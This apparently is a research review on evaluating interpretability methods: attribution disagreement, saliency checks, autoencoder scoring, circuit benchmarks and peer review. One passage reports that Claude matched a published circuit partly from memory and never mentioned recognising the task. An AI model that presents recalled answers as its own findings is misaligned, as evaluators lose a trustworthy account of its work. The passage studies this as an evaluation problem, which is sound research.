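- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, a way of dividing credit for the output among the words. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

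They trained each model three times and explained its predictions on 500 texts per dataset each time. These are the values of tau for DistilBERT, averaged over the five datasets:

| | LIME | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Grad-SHAP | Deep-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| LIME | | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | | | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
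| DeepLIFT | | | | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Grad-SHAP | | | | | 0.09 |

Only two pairs of methods showed clearly higher agreement than the rest, and in both, one method is built on the other. Their agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 on individual datasets. No other pair scored above 0.29 on any dataset, and most were well below 0.25. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP averaged 0.09, even though they are supposed to approximate the same quantity.

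Excluding the two related pairs, the attribution methods had an average agreement of 0.11 with each other, while attention had an average agreement of 0.17 with them. The standard that counted against attention would therefore count even more strongly against LIME. The LSTM results were more reassuring, with an average agreement of 0.43 between unrelated attribution methods and much better agreement on film reviews than on pairs of sentences. But attention agreed with them no better on the LSTM (0.18).

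Suppose an analyst uses the five attribution methods to decide which of two words mattered more to DistilBERT, and goes with the majority. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP will agree about 74% of the time, and DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP about 76%. Any other pair will agree about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The five votes are therefore closer to three independent ones. Replacing LIME with another variant of Integrated Gradients would give that family three of the five votes, and it could then decide most results without any new evidence about the model. This is the problem of correlated errors in jury theorems, and here it comes from which software people happen to install.

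If there is one correct ranking, disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two methods order a pair of words differently, one of them must be wrong. Two unrelated methods disagree on about 45% of pairs, so their error rates add up to at least 45%, and one of them must get at least 22% of pairs wrong.

Neely and colleagues doubt that there is one correct ranking of words by importance, because a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does and several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, when two words contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important. They also show a film review where most methods highlight the word "technically" and the heatmaps look roughly alike, although the average tau is 0.01. Some of the disagreement therefore concerns words that hardly matter.

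In their 2021 paper they recommended diagnostic tests of each method, but in 2022 they suggested trying various methods and having a person determine which explanations "align with human intuition" for the use in question, possibly alongside such tests. This makes sense for one of their examples, a moderator looking for the offending passage in a flagged post, because the moderator can read the passage and judge it directly. It is a poor way to find out whether an explanation is correct, because it replaces agreement among methods with one person's judgement, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that human judgement measures plausibility. If a classifier relied on punctuation, the accurate explanation would fail this test.

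Biologists already know some of the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to, so they can partly check explanations of genomic models against them. A 2026 position paper, *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, reports that different explanation methods often contradict each other about the same prediction and can miss known patterns. A method that misses a known pattern isn't necessarily wrong, because the model may have reached its prediction some other way. The paper therefore treats biological validity and faithfulness to the model as separate requirements.

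### What people do when explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

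The researchers then measured disagreement in those terms, which avoids some of tau's problems. For a news classifier, they compared the top 11 words from each pair of methods. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the words held the same rank in both lists. On a dataset about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other.

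In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, another SHAP variant, 67% of the times it was offered, and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it came out. For another third, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and for 23%, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants said they had seen explanations disagree in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two proposed measuring something like faithfulness.

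One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought the data might be biased. If the network did depend on age and race, that would be the most important thing for an auditor to learn. Anyone who chose the explanation with more sensible-looking features could easily have rejected the one that showed this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another response, a training routine that changes the model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. The paper concedes that better agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable. The hoped-for benefits are that people may trust the explanations more and that the choice of method may matter less. The routine could be a real improvement if it produces a simpler model, since two earlier studies, one by Jain and Wallace and one by Krishna and colleagues,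 found better agreement on simpler models. But once training rewards agreement directly, agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Pictures that look right

People judge pictures even more quickly than lists of words. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's output, and people readily believe a map that traces the outline of a bird. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues ran a sanity check on such maps. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and drew the maps again. A network with random weights can't recognise birds, so a map that explains recognition should change.

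Maps made from plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that draws crisp outlines, hardly did. The latter resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in any photograph without using a classifier. People had found these maps convincing because they showed the bird clearly, but they would have shown it almost as clearly if the network had learned nothing.

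Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks had confounded the check's results, so some of the failures might reflect the tasks more than the methods. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can pass the check easily. They also pointed out that parts of the network with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output even after the layers above them are randomised, so even a correct map should change only partly. The check can still expose a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

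### Descriptions that a language model can use

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method that uses language models to do the inspection, originally for single neurons. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Collect texts on which the neuron or autoencoder item is most active.
2. Have a language model read them and write a short description, such as "words expressing kindness".
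3. Give only this description to a language model, along with new texts, and have it predict where the item is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the item's actual activity.

Several versions of the last two steps are in use. As van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe them, simulation predicts the activity at each word, detection predicts which texts activate the item, and fuzzing asks whether marked words within a text fit the description. In a simple form of detection, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses, the automated interpretability score is the share of texts that the model gets right:

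$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{active texts recognised} + \text{inactive texts recognised}}{\text{all texts}}$$

If half of the texts activate the item, guessing scores 0.5.

Testing a description by its predictions is better than asking people whether it looks right, because the predictions are compared with the item's real activity. But the predictions depend on a short description in ordinary language. Suppose an item responds to a combination of circumstances that has no common name, and the description captures only the most obvious part of it. On a test with 50 active texts and 50 inactive ones, the language model might recognise 20 of the active texts and all the inactive ones, for a score of 0.70. An item that responds to a single word could score close to 1. The score doesn't measure which of the two items matters more to the model being studied.

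*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a network in which few neurons are active at a time with ordinary dense ones, scoring how well short descriptions predict the neurons' activity. The sparse network's neurons scored 0.866. Those of a dense network that predicts text equally well scored 0.605, only a little better than guessing, even though together they must be doing useful work. This is only indirect evidence about real features without names, because a single neuron in a dense network often responds to several unrelated things and may not count as one feature. A cleaner test would plant a feature with no everyday name in a network and score it the same way.

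A low score can also be due to the language model that wrote the description. Van der Ben and colleagues had different language models describe the same items and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between the items. These differences accounted for 30% of the variation in fuzzing scores on one model and 13% on another. For detection scores, the figures were 75% and 85%.

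### Good scores from untrained networks

More surprisingly, trivial items could score well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the saliency check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then scored 100 items from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing.

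In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell almost to chance in a control where each word got a fresh random code every time it appeared, so they weren't meaningless, but they didn't show whether the network had learned anything. In an earlier comparison on single-layer models, Bricken and colleagues found that scores did separate trained networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smaller models.

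Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the structure may come from the text itself. Most words are rare, and random weights may preserve enough of the input for an autoencoder to find an item that responds to a single word. Such an item reflects a real pattern, but the pattern was in the text before the network processed it. They also measured how widely each item's activity was spread across different words. It became more spread out in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect of more abstract features, but not in the random networks. The scores hardly reflected this difference, so a researcher who found an abstract feature would get about as much credit as one who found a detector for a single word.

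Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) both extended and qualified this result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version, whose dictionary directions could turn no more than 37 degrees from their random starting points, scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. That limit still left room for learning. When they kept fixed the part that decides which texts activate an item, only about 30% of items scored above 0.7. They also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. Autoencoders may therefore miss rare features before anyone can score them.

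Some searches find little or no structure in untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in a model's raw dimensions. With the same procedure and threshold, it found none of 175 candidate features in random versions of two models and 11 of 175 in a random version of a third.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices such as which texts to sample affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. When they drew a new random sample from the same collection of texts, the ten items that scored highest on simulation, detection or purity (a measure of whether strong activity is exclusive to the described concept) overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict.

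In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that one could do well on a public set of fuzzing tests without reading the descriptions. The software marked an average of 3.6 words in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. A rule that only counted the marks, given the number in the wrong examples, was correct 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that had read the descriptions. On fresh items and without that hint, a counting rule still scored 90%, compared with the models' 84%. There is no sign that the language models used this shortcut, and removing it did not change the score of the one model Chen retested. On texts without such clues, predictions from the real descriptions had a correlation of 0.33 with the items' activity, compared with 0.01 for shuffled descriptions. The descriptions therefore contain information, but a high score on the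 original tests is weak evidence that they do.

As a further test, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes checking whether an autoencoder's items reappear when it is trained again from a different random start. The paper also found high detection scores on a random GPT-2, but the items from that network did not reappear. Reappearance is another kind of agreement, between repeated runs of one method, and here it separates the trained network from the random one where the scores do not. However, autoencoders trained on the same data from different starts also learn partly different items on trained networks, so a real feature that turns up in only one run would fail the test.

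## What happens when new methods are scored against published circuits or ranked on leaderboards?

The quickest way to show that a new circuit-finding method works is to run it on a task where somebody has already found a circuit by hand, such as the Mary sentence, and count how many of the same attention heads it finds. Any mistake in that reference circuit then affects the score of every method compared with it.

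### A ceiling on correct answers

Suppose that the true circuit for some task has 20 heads. The reference circuit also lists 20, but only 14 of them are right, so it includes six wrong heads and misses six true ones. Precision is the share of a method's heads that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's heads that the method finds. A perfect method returns the 20 true heads and scores

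$$\text{precision} = \text{recall} = \frac{14}{20} = 70\%$$

A method that copies the reference scores 100% on both. If its developer then replaces one of the wrong heads with one of the missing true ones, both scores drop to 95%, and each further correction lowers them by another five points. Any method that returns 20 heads and scores above 70% must include at least one of the reference's wrong heads.

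The ceiling can also rank a worse method above a better one. Suppose method A finds 18 of the true heads and adds two wrong ones that are not in the reference. It scores between 60% and 70%. Method B finds only 12 true heads, all of them in the reference, but it works much like the technique that produced the reference, so it repeats five of the reference's six mistakes and scores 85%.

Overlap can separate a useless method from a decent one, but it becomes unreliable when a method is about as accurate as the reference. Picking 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random will match about three of the reference's heads, for a score of 14%. A method that finds half of the true heads and picks the rest at random will score about 37%.

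The figure of 14 out of 20 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any published circuit. One well-known gap is that the hand-found circuit for the Mary sentence leaves out the MLPs, the network's other main type of component, which process each position in the text separately. Hanna and colleagues therefore had to leave out the MLPs when they measured overlap with this circuit, and they warn that this probably makes the comparison somewhat flawed.

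### The right heads in a circuit that does not work

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. Activation patching tests one at a time, which is slow. A faster method called edge attribution patching estimates the effect of all of them at once, using a normal sentence and a corrupted version that leads to a different answer. For the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

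$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal sentence and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how steeply the model's error $L$ rises as the input to $v$ changes. The method multiplies the change in $u$'s output by this slope, which assumes the slope stays constant over the whole change.

The slope at the starting point is often a poor guide to an edge's importance. If the slope is flat there and gets steep further along, an important edge gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues fixed this by averaging the slope over five blends of the two sentences, an idea borrowed from Integrated Gradients. This takes about five times as long, which is still fast.

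By the usual standard, the original method didn't need fixing, because earlier researchers had shown that it recovered most of the components in hand-found circuits. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness instead. They kept the circuit's edges as they were, set all the others to their corrupted values, and computed the same ratio as the circuit leaderboard, where 0 means none of the model's behaviour and 1 means all of it. On the Mary task, the whole model prefers the right name by 3.80 on normal sentences and by 0.03 on corrupted ones, so for a circuit that prefers it by 2.3,

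$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{2.3 - 0.03}{3.80 - 0.03} \approx 0.60$$

They then looked for the smallest circuit from the original method that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components. On the Mary task, that circuit was 0% faithful. They did the same for a task where GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The circuit for that task was 51% faithful.

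A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail if it lacks an important connection between them. On a grammar task, where the model has to follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", the original method left out the edge from the input words to the first MLP. At around 250 edges, the original method's circuit overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than the improved method's did, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think the missing edge is the likely reason.

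In these cases, a bad circuit scored well on overlap. Penalizing a novel finding would be the opposite error, where a good circuit scores badly, and there is less evidence of that. On the "greater than 41" task, the improved method was more faithful and also matched the hand-found circuit better, so judging by overlap would have picked the better method.

Hanna and colleagues also took circuits for nine tasks and ran each one on the other tasks. Circuits that shared more components did generally work better on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.86. Overlap was informative mainly at the extremes. One circuit completes phrases like "diamonds, and other" with a category, and another completes "Tirana, the capital of" with a country. Of all the components in either circuit, 58% are in both. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit achieved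 only 0.2 on categories. A single overlap figure can't predict both results. (The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains the difference.)

A circuit can score perfectly on this measure of faithfulness and still lack components that work against the right answer. Checking its overlap with a complete reference circuit would reveal the omission. Hanna and colleagues accept this in principle but say that hand-found circuits may not be reliable enough to serve as the reference.

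### Grading an agent against the literature

Overlap scores measure only how well a method locates a circuit. Haklay and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could work out what a circuit's components do, and graded its answers against published explanations. Their agent, which runs on the 2025 language model Claude Opus 4.1, starts with 20 example sentences and a list of the components in a known circuit, then studies each component separately.

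1. It reads some initial results. These show which words the component attends to and which next words its output would favour.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses about what the component does.
3. It designs experiments to choose between them, including activation patching on sentences it makes up itself.
4. It reads the results and either starts another round or writes a final description.

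The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function. For comparison, in a simpler "one-shot" system, Claude received a fixed set of results for each component and wrote a description straight away.

The answer key came from published studies of six tasks:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary sentence | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
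| Mary sentence | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Year greater than 41 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The original circuit for the Mary sentence had 26 heads in seven classes, but the answer key has only 18 in six. It leaves out the backup heads, the biggest surprise in the original study, so an agent could not get credit for explaining them.

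Haklay and colleagues used three metrics. For component functionality accuracy, GPT-5 matched the agent's description of each component to the published description that fitted it best, and the score is the share of components matched to their own published description. Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to descriptions of whole groups. Component assignment accuracy compares only the groupings. For example, the published groups might be heads 1, 2 and 3, and heads 4 and 5, while the agent puts 1 and 2 together and 3, 4 and 5 together. Four of the five heads match under the best pairing of the two groupings, so the agent scores 80%, even if head 3 really does belong with 4 and 5.

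The agent did about as well as the one-shot system. Both did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the published explanations. Haklay and colleagues then examined the disagreements and found that the agent wasn't always wrong.

One example is head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, which the published study labels a previous-token head, meaning one that attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. That is probably far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but an agent that accurately reported the exceptions could lose marks for it.

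Haklay and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in LLaMA-7B. The task uses sentences like "The apple is in Box F", and the published study describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. By their figures, only 12 of the heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. One head did so 90% of the time and another only 2%. For head 24.5, the word that its output favoured most was a wrong object in 66% of cases. The label may still describe the group as a whole, since replacing a head's output rarely made the right answer more likely. But it fits many individual heads only loosely, and scoring against the published circuit assumes that it fits each one exactly.

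The test format is also a problem because GPT-5 matches each description to one on the published list, so a correct description of a role that nobody has reported has no right match. Extra detail doesn't raise the score either. In one run, the agent tested head 9.9, a name mover, on sentences about companies and concluded that it works only for human names, a restriction that the published description doesn't include. If the agent was right, it had learned something new about the most studied circuit in the field, but this didn't raise its score.

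### Remembering the answer

A system can also match the published findings because it has read them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the three name movers and the four heads that steer them away from the repeated name, all with the correct numbers. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. This recall would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, and its answers contained mistakes.

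On the box task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit, but it still guessed a similar algorithm. Only a few simple behaviours have published circuits, and their explanations tend to be the ones an informed person would guess. An agent that relies on memory or good guesses comes close to the method that copies the reference, which beat the perfect method in the example above.

To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it saw them:

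$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

$\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the results are intact, to 1, where they are pure noise. If Claude were reciting from memory, noise should make little difference. Accuracy on the Mary task hardly changed up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.7 and then fell substantially for both systems, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

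The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. It might reflect memory, but Claude could also have found the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to one name. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the name keeps at least 27%, while a false peak of 63% usually lands on some other word. If the false peak moves from sentence to sentence, comparing ten sentences would still reveal the name.

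The experiment also doesn't show what Claude would do if clean results contradicted the published account. Claude could follow the evidence or explain it away, and an experiment that uses noise can't show which. Testing this would require a network whose heads have known roles that differ from the published ones.

### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to score groupings without an answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to (called KQ) and another that determines what it copies from them (OV). They swapped each set between every pair of heads in a circuit and measured how much the model's predictions changed over 40 examples:

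$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is 0 if they are identical. A grouping is good if heads are close to the others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score expresses this for each head as

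$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the head's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.33. The score for a grouping is the average over its heads, and it can range from −1 to 1.

The table gives the results for five of the six tasks. It omits the sixth, about years, because all the heads in that task belong to a single group, so there is nothing to compare. The last column is Kendall's tau between the swap score and agreement with the published groups, across repeated runs.

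| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Best run of either system | Tau with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary sentence, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Mary sentence, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.38 |

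The published groups did much better than random ones, which is evidence that the human researchers had found something real. But on three of the five tasks, at least one machine-made grouping scored higher. Each system had fifteen attempts per task, so some of these wins could be luck. A metric based on agreement with the published groups could not have shown any such wins, because those groups would have scored 100% by definition.

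Haklay and colleagues support their metric partly by its positive correlation with the published groups on four of the tasks. But if the metric's credibility depends on agreement with experts, any disagreement counts against it, and it can't be used to correct them. On Pythia-160M, the correlation is practically zero, which could mean that the metric failed on this model or that the published groups are poor. This circuit includes head 2.6, whose label is doubtful, but one head out of 14 isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

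I still think the correlation is defensible as a one-off check. The metric's calculation uses no expert opinion, so once people trust the metric, they can apply it to circuits that nobody has labelled. Checking it against expert opinion on a few ordinary circuits doesn't commit anyone to accepting expert opinion on every circuit.

The metric's own weaknesses are a bigger worry. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output will change little, even if the heads do different things. Two heads that do the same job in different layers may fail the test because they receive different inputs. The score applies only to the grouping, so a coherent group with a wrong description would still score well. Networks with planted circuits would be a better check than expert opinion because their correct groups are known.

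### A leaderboard that runs the model

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, scores methods by intervening on the model. If someone submitted the hand-found circuit for the Mary sentence, its score would depend on how well it reproduced the model's behaviour.

The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, entrants say which components and edges matter for a task, and the organisers measure the faithfulness of the resulting circuits at several sizes. In the causal variable track, entrants say where in a model's internal values a particular quantity is stored, such as the carried one in addition. A model that adds 13 and 25 should answer 38, with no carry. If somebody replaces the part of its internal values that supposedly holds the carry with the same part from a sum that has one, such as 17 plus 25, the answer should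 become 48. The score is the share of examples where the model's answer changes as predicted.

Entrants in this track supply a featurizer, a function that translates the internal values into a new set of coordinates, and say which coordinates hold the quantity. A sparse autoencoder is one kind of featurizer, and in 2025 it was among the most popular tools in the field. Here are some of the benchmark's results for Llama 3.1, as a percentage of successful changes averaged over layers:

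| Method | Country of a city | Carried one | Multiple-choice answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 58 | 54 | 94 |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 53 | 47 | 86 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 50 | 38 | 80 |
| All internal values at once | 47 | 35 | 77 |

Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the internal values that makes the intervention work. The second and third methods learn which coordinates to swap, and differ only in that one uses the network's own coordinates and the other uses the autoencoder's. The autoencoder's coordinates did worse in all three columns, and also had a lower average in the other nine comparisons that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

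Mueller and colleagues concluded that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary dimensions. The one exception they mention is the continent of a city in Gemma 2, where the features were slightly ahead at the best layer (72% against 71%). Their overall conclusion was unfavorable to a popular method, and a test based on agreement probably would not have produced it. In this case, though, ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, did publish the dissenting result.

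This result applies only to quantities that researchers chose in advance, and every method in the table except the last had training examples to help find them. The main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it might find something nobody thought to look for, but such a finding could not raise its score on this track.

### Two scores and several winners

In the circuit track, faithfulness can exceed 1. GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right name, and a circuit that leaves them out will prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Whether this is good depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which parts make the model good at a task may not mind, but someone who wants to know how the model actually behaves should. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. The circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is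 better. The circuit–model distance, or CMD, is the area between the curve and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| \, dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges and $f$ is its faithfulness. The best CMD is 0. If a method's circuits all have a faithfulness of 2, its CPR is an impressive 2, but its CMD is 1, the same as for circuits that do nothing at all.

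The *Shared Task* at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, opened the benchmark to competitors in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, and three of the teams competed in the circuit track. The organisers scored the entries on a private test set, which for the Mary task used names and objects that were not in the public data.

Mondorf and colleagues' best entry averaged the edge scores of four existing methods. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, it reached a CPR of 2.43, the highest of any method. So agreement between methods was useful here, though it looked unreliable for word attributions. A simpler version averaged only three variants of edge attribution patching, and it beat all three on the Mary task in both GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5. But averaging hurt on multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5, where the average scored 0.79 and the best of the three variants scored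 1.16 by itself.

Nikankin and colleagues instead looked for agreement across resampled data. They recalculated each edge's score on each sample and dropped edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Their entry did especially well on CMD. Both teams used agreement to build a circuit, but the circuit was scored by intervening on the model, so the score could have revealed an important edge that the averaging had hidden.

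*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. Later papers have also found no clear winner. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which studies circuits at the level of single neurons, reports that its attribution method ranked first on the CMD metric for three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and second for the other two.

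In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported that its method, MAttr, ranked first on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6. This must be a CPR score, since a CMD of 5.6 would be very poor. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared MAttr's released circuits with those of its own method on twelve combinations of model and task. It found that MAttr's higher CPR came mostly from overshooting the full model. Its CMD results average about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for the newer method. Random circuits in the shared task scored between 0.68 and 0.75, but on different test data, so the comparison is rough. The evidence also comes from a paper presenting a competing method, though that paper acknowledges that MAttr's circuits become faithful at smaller sizes.

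None of these methods had to resemble a published circuit to do well, which counts against the idea that leaderboards as such hold back new methods. But a good score doesn't prove that a circuit is correct. The benchmark includes one small model with a planted circuit, where the organisers can check how well a method ranks the true edges above the false ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Edge attribution patching with average values as the substitute scored 0.78, and one integrated-gradients variant scored 0.71. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, the order was reversed, with CMDs of 0.29 and 0.03 (lower is better). One planted circuit isn't enough to show which ranking to trust. The CMD test uses corrupted sentences as its substitute inputs, which may favour methods that use them too.

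### What an entry cannot contain

The benchmark covers a handful of tasks: the Mary sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions and, in the second track, facts about cities. It includes a model only on tasks where the model is at least 75% accurate. A discovery about why a model fails at something, or about a behaviour that isn't on the list, can't be scored. *Matryoshka attribution* added four grammar tasks and three new ways of dividing up the network, but results on these don't count towards the official ranking.

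A circuit entry consists of either importance scores for nodes and edges or nine circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model's components. It can't include a description of what any component does. The backup heads would be hard to enter as a discovery, because they are interesting for what they do when other heads are missing. Brunello and colleagues, the third team in the circuit track, developed a method that scores whole paths through the network, but the format accepts only nodes and edges.

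In the second track, entrants have to accept the organisers' account of which quantities the model computes. For the carried one in addition problems, the best method reached only 65% even at its best layer, compared with nearly 100% for multiple-choice answers. The methods may be bad at finding the carry, or the model may add numbers without using one, but a researcher who discovered that it did so couldn't submit that finding. More flexible featurizers can raise the scores, but the organisers warn that these may find quantities the model doesn't use.

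*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing circuit benchmarks test only how well methods locate circuits, and introduces a benchmark for explanations, based on networks with planted circuits. An agent can then get credit for an explanation that no human has published. Findings about ordinary models that fit none of these benchmark formats still have to convince human reviewers.

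## Does peer review turn away novel work?

Journals, conferences and funders ask experts to judge work before they publish it or pay for it. Many researchers have a story about these peer reviewers turning down something great. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the basic forces of physics, for being "too removed from reality". But as Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues point out in *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), people seldom tell stories about novel papers that were accepted without trouble. A fair test has to include both accepted and rejected work, and measure novelty without hindsight.

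### A grant competition with randomly assigned judges

The best evidence of a penalty for novelty comes from a grant competition at an American medical school. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. The evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

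Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by novelty, which they measured as the percentage of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life science papers. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so if 20 of them were new, the proposal's novelty was about 30%.

They estimated that going from the least novel proposal to the most novel lowered the score by 2.67 points, which is about one standard deviation of all the scores. A little novelty raised the score, though, and the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals.

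Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so this estimate depends on statistical controls for factors such as the topic and the author's publication record. The controls were available for only 689 of the scores, which covers roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. The most novel fifth may therefore have contained only about ten proposals. If a few of those were weak in ways the controls missed, the result could look much the same without any penalty for novelty. Boudreau and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their controls explained almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate adjustment for every proposal did.

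Boudreau and colleagues also checked whether evaluators were simply less sure about unfamiliar ideas. That would have made the scores for novel proposals more scattered, but they were lower and just as close together as the others. The researchers suspect that experts misread ideas that don't fit what they know. They couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average, in which case lower scores would be correct.

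Self-interest is a less likely explanation. Specialists protecting their own ideas should have been especially hard on novel proposals close to their own work, and Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of that. Specialists were harsher on everything in their area, by about one point across the full range of closeness. (Here the random assignment does establish cause and effect.)

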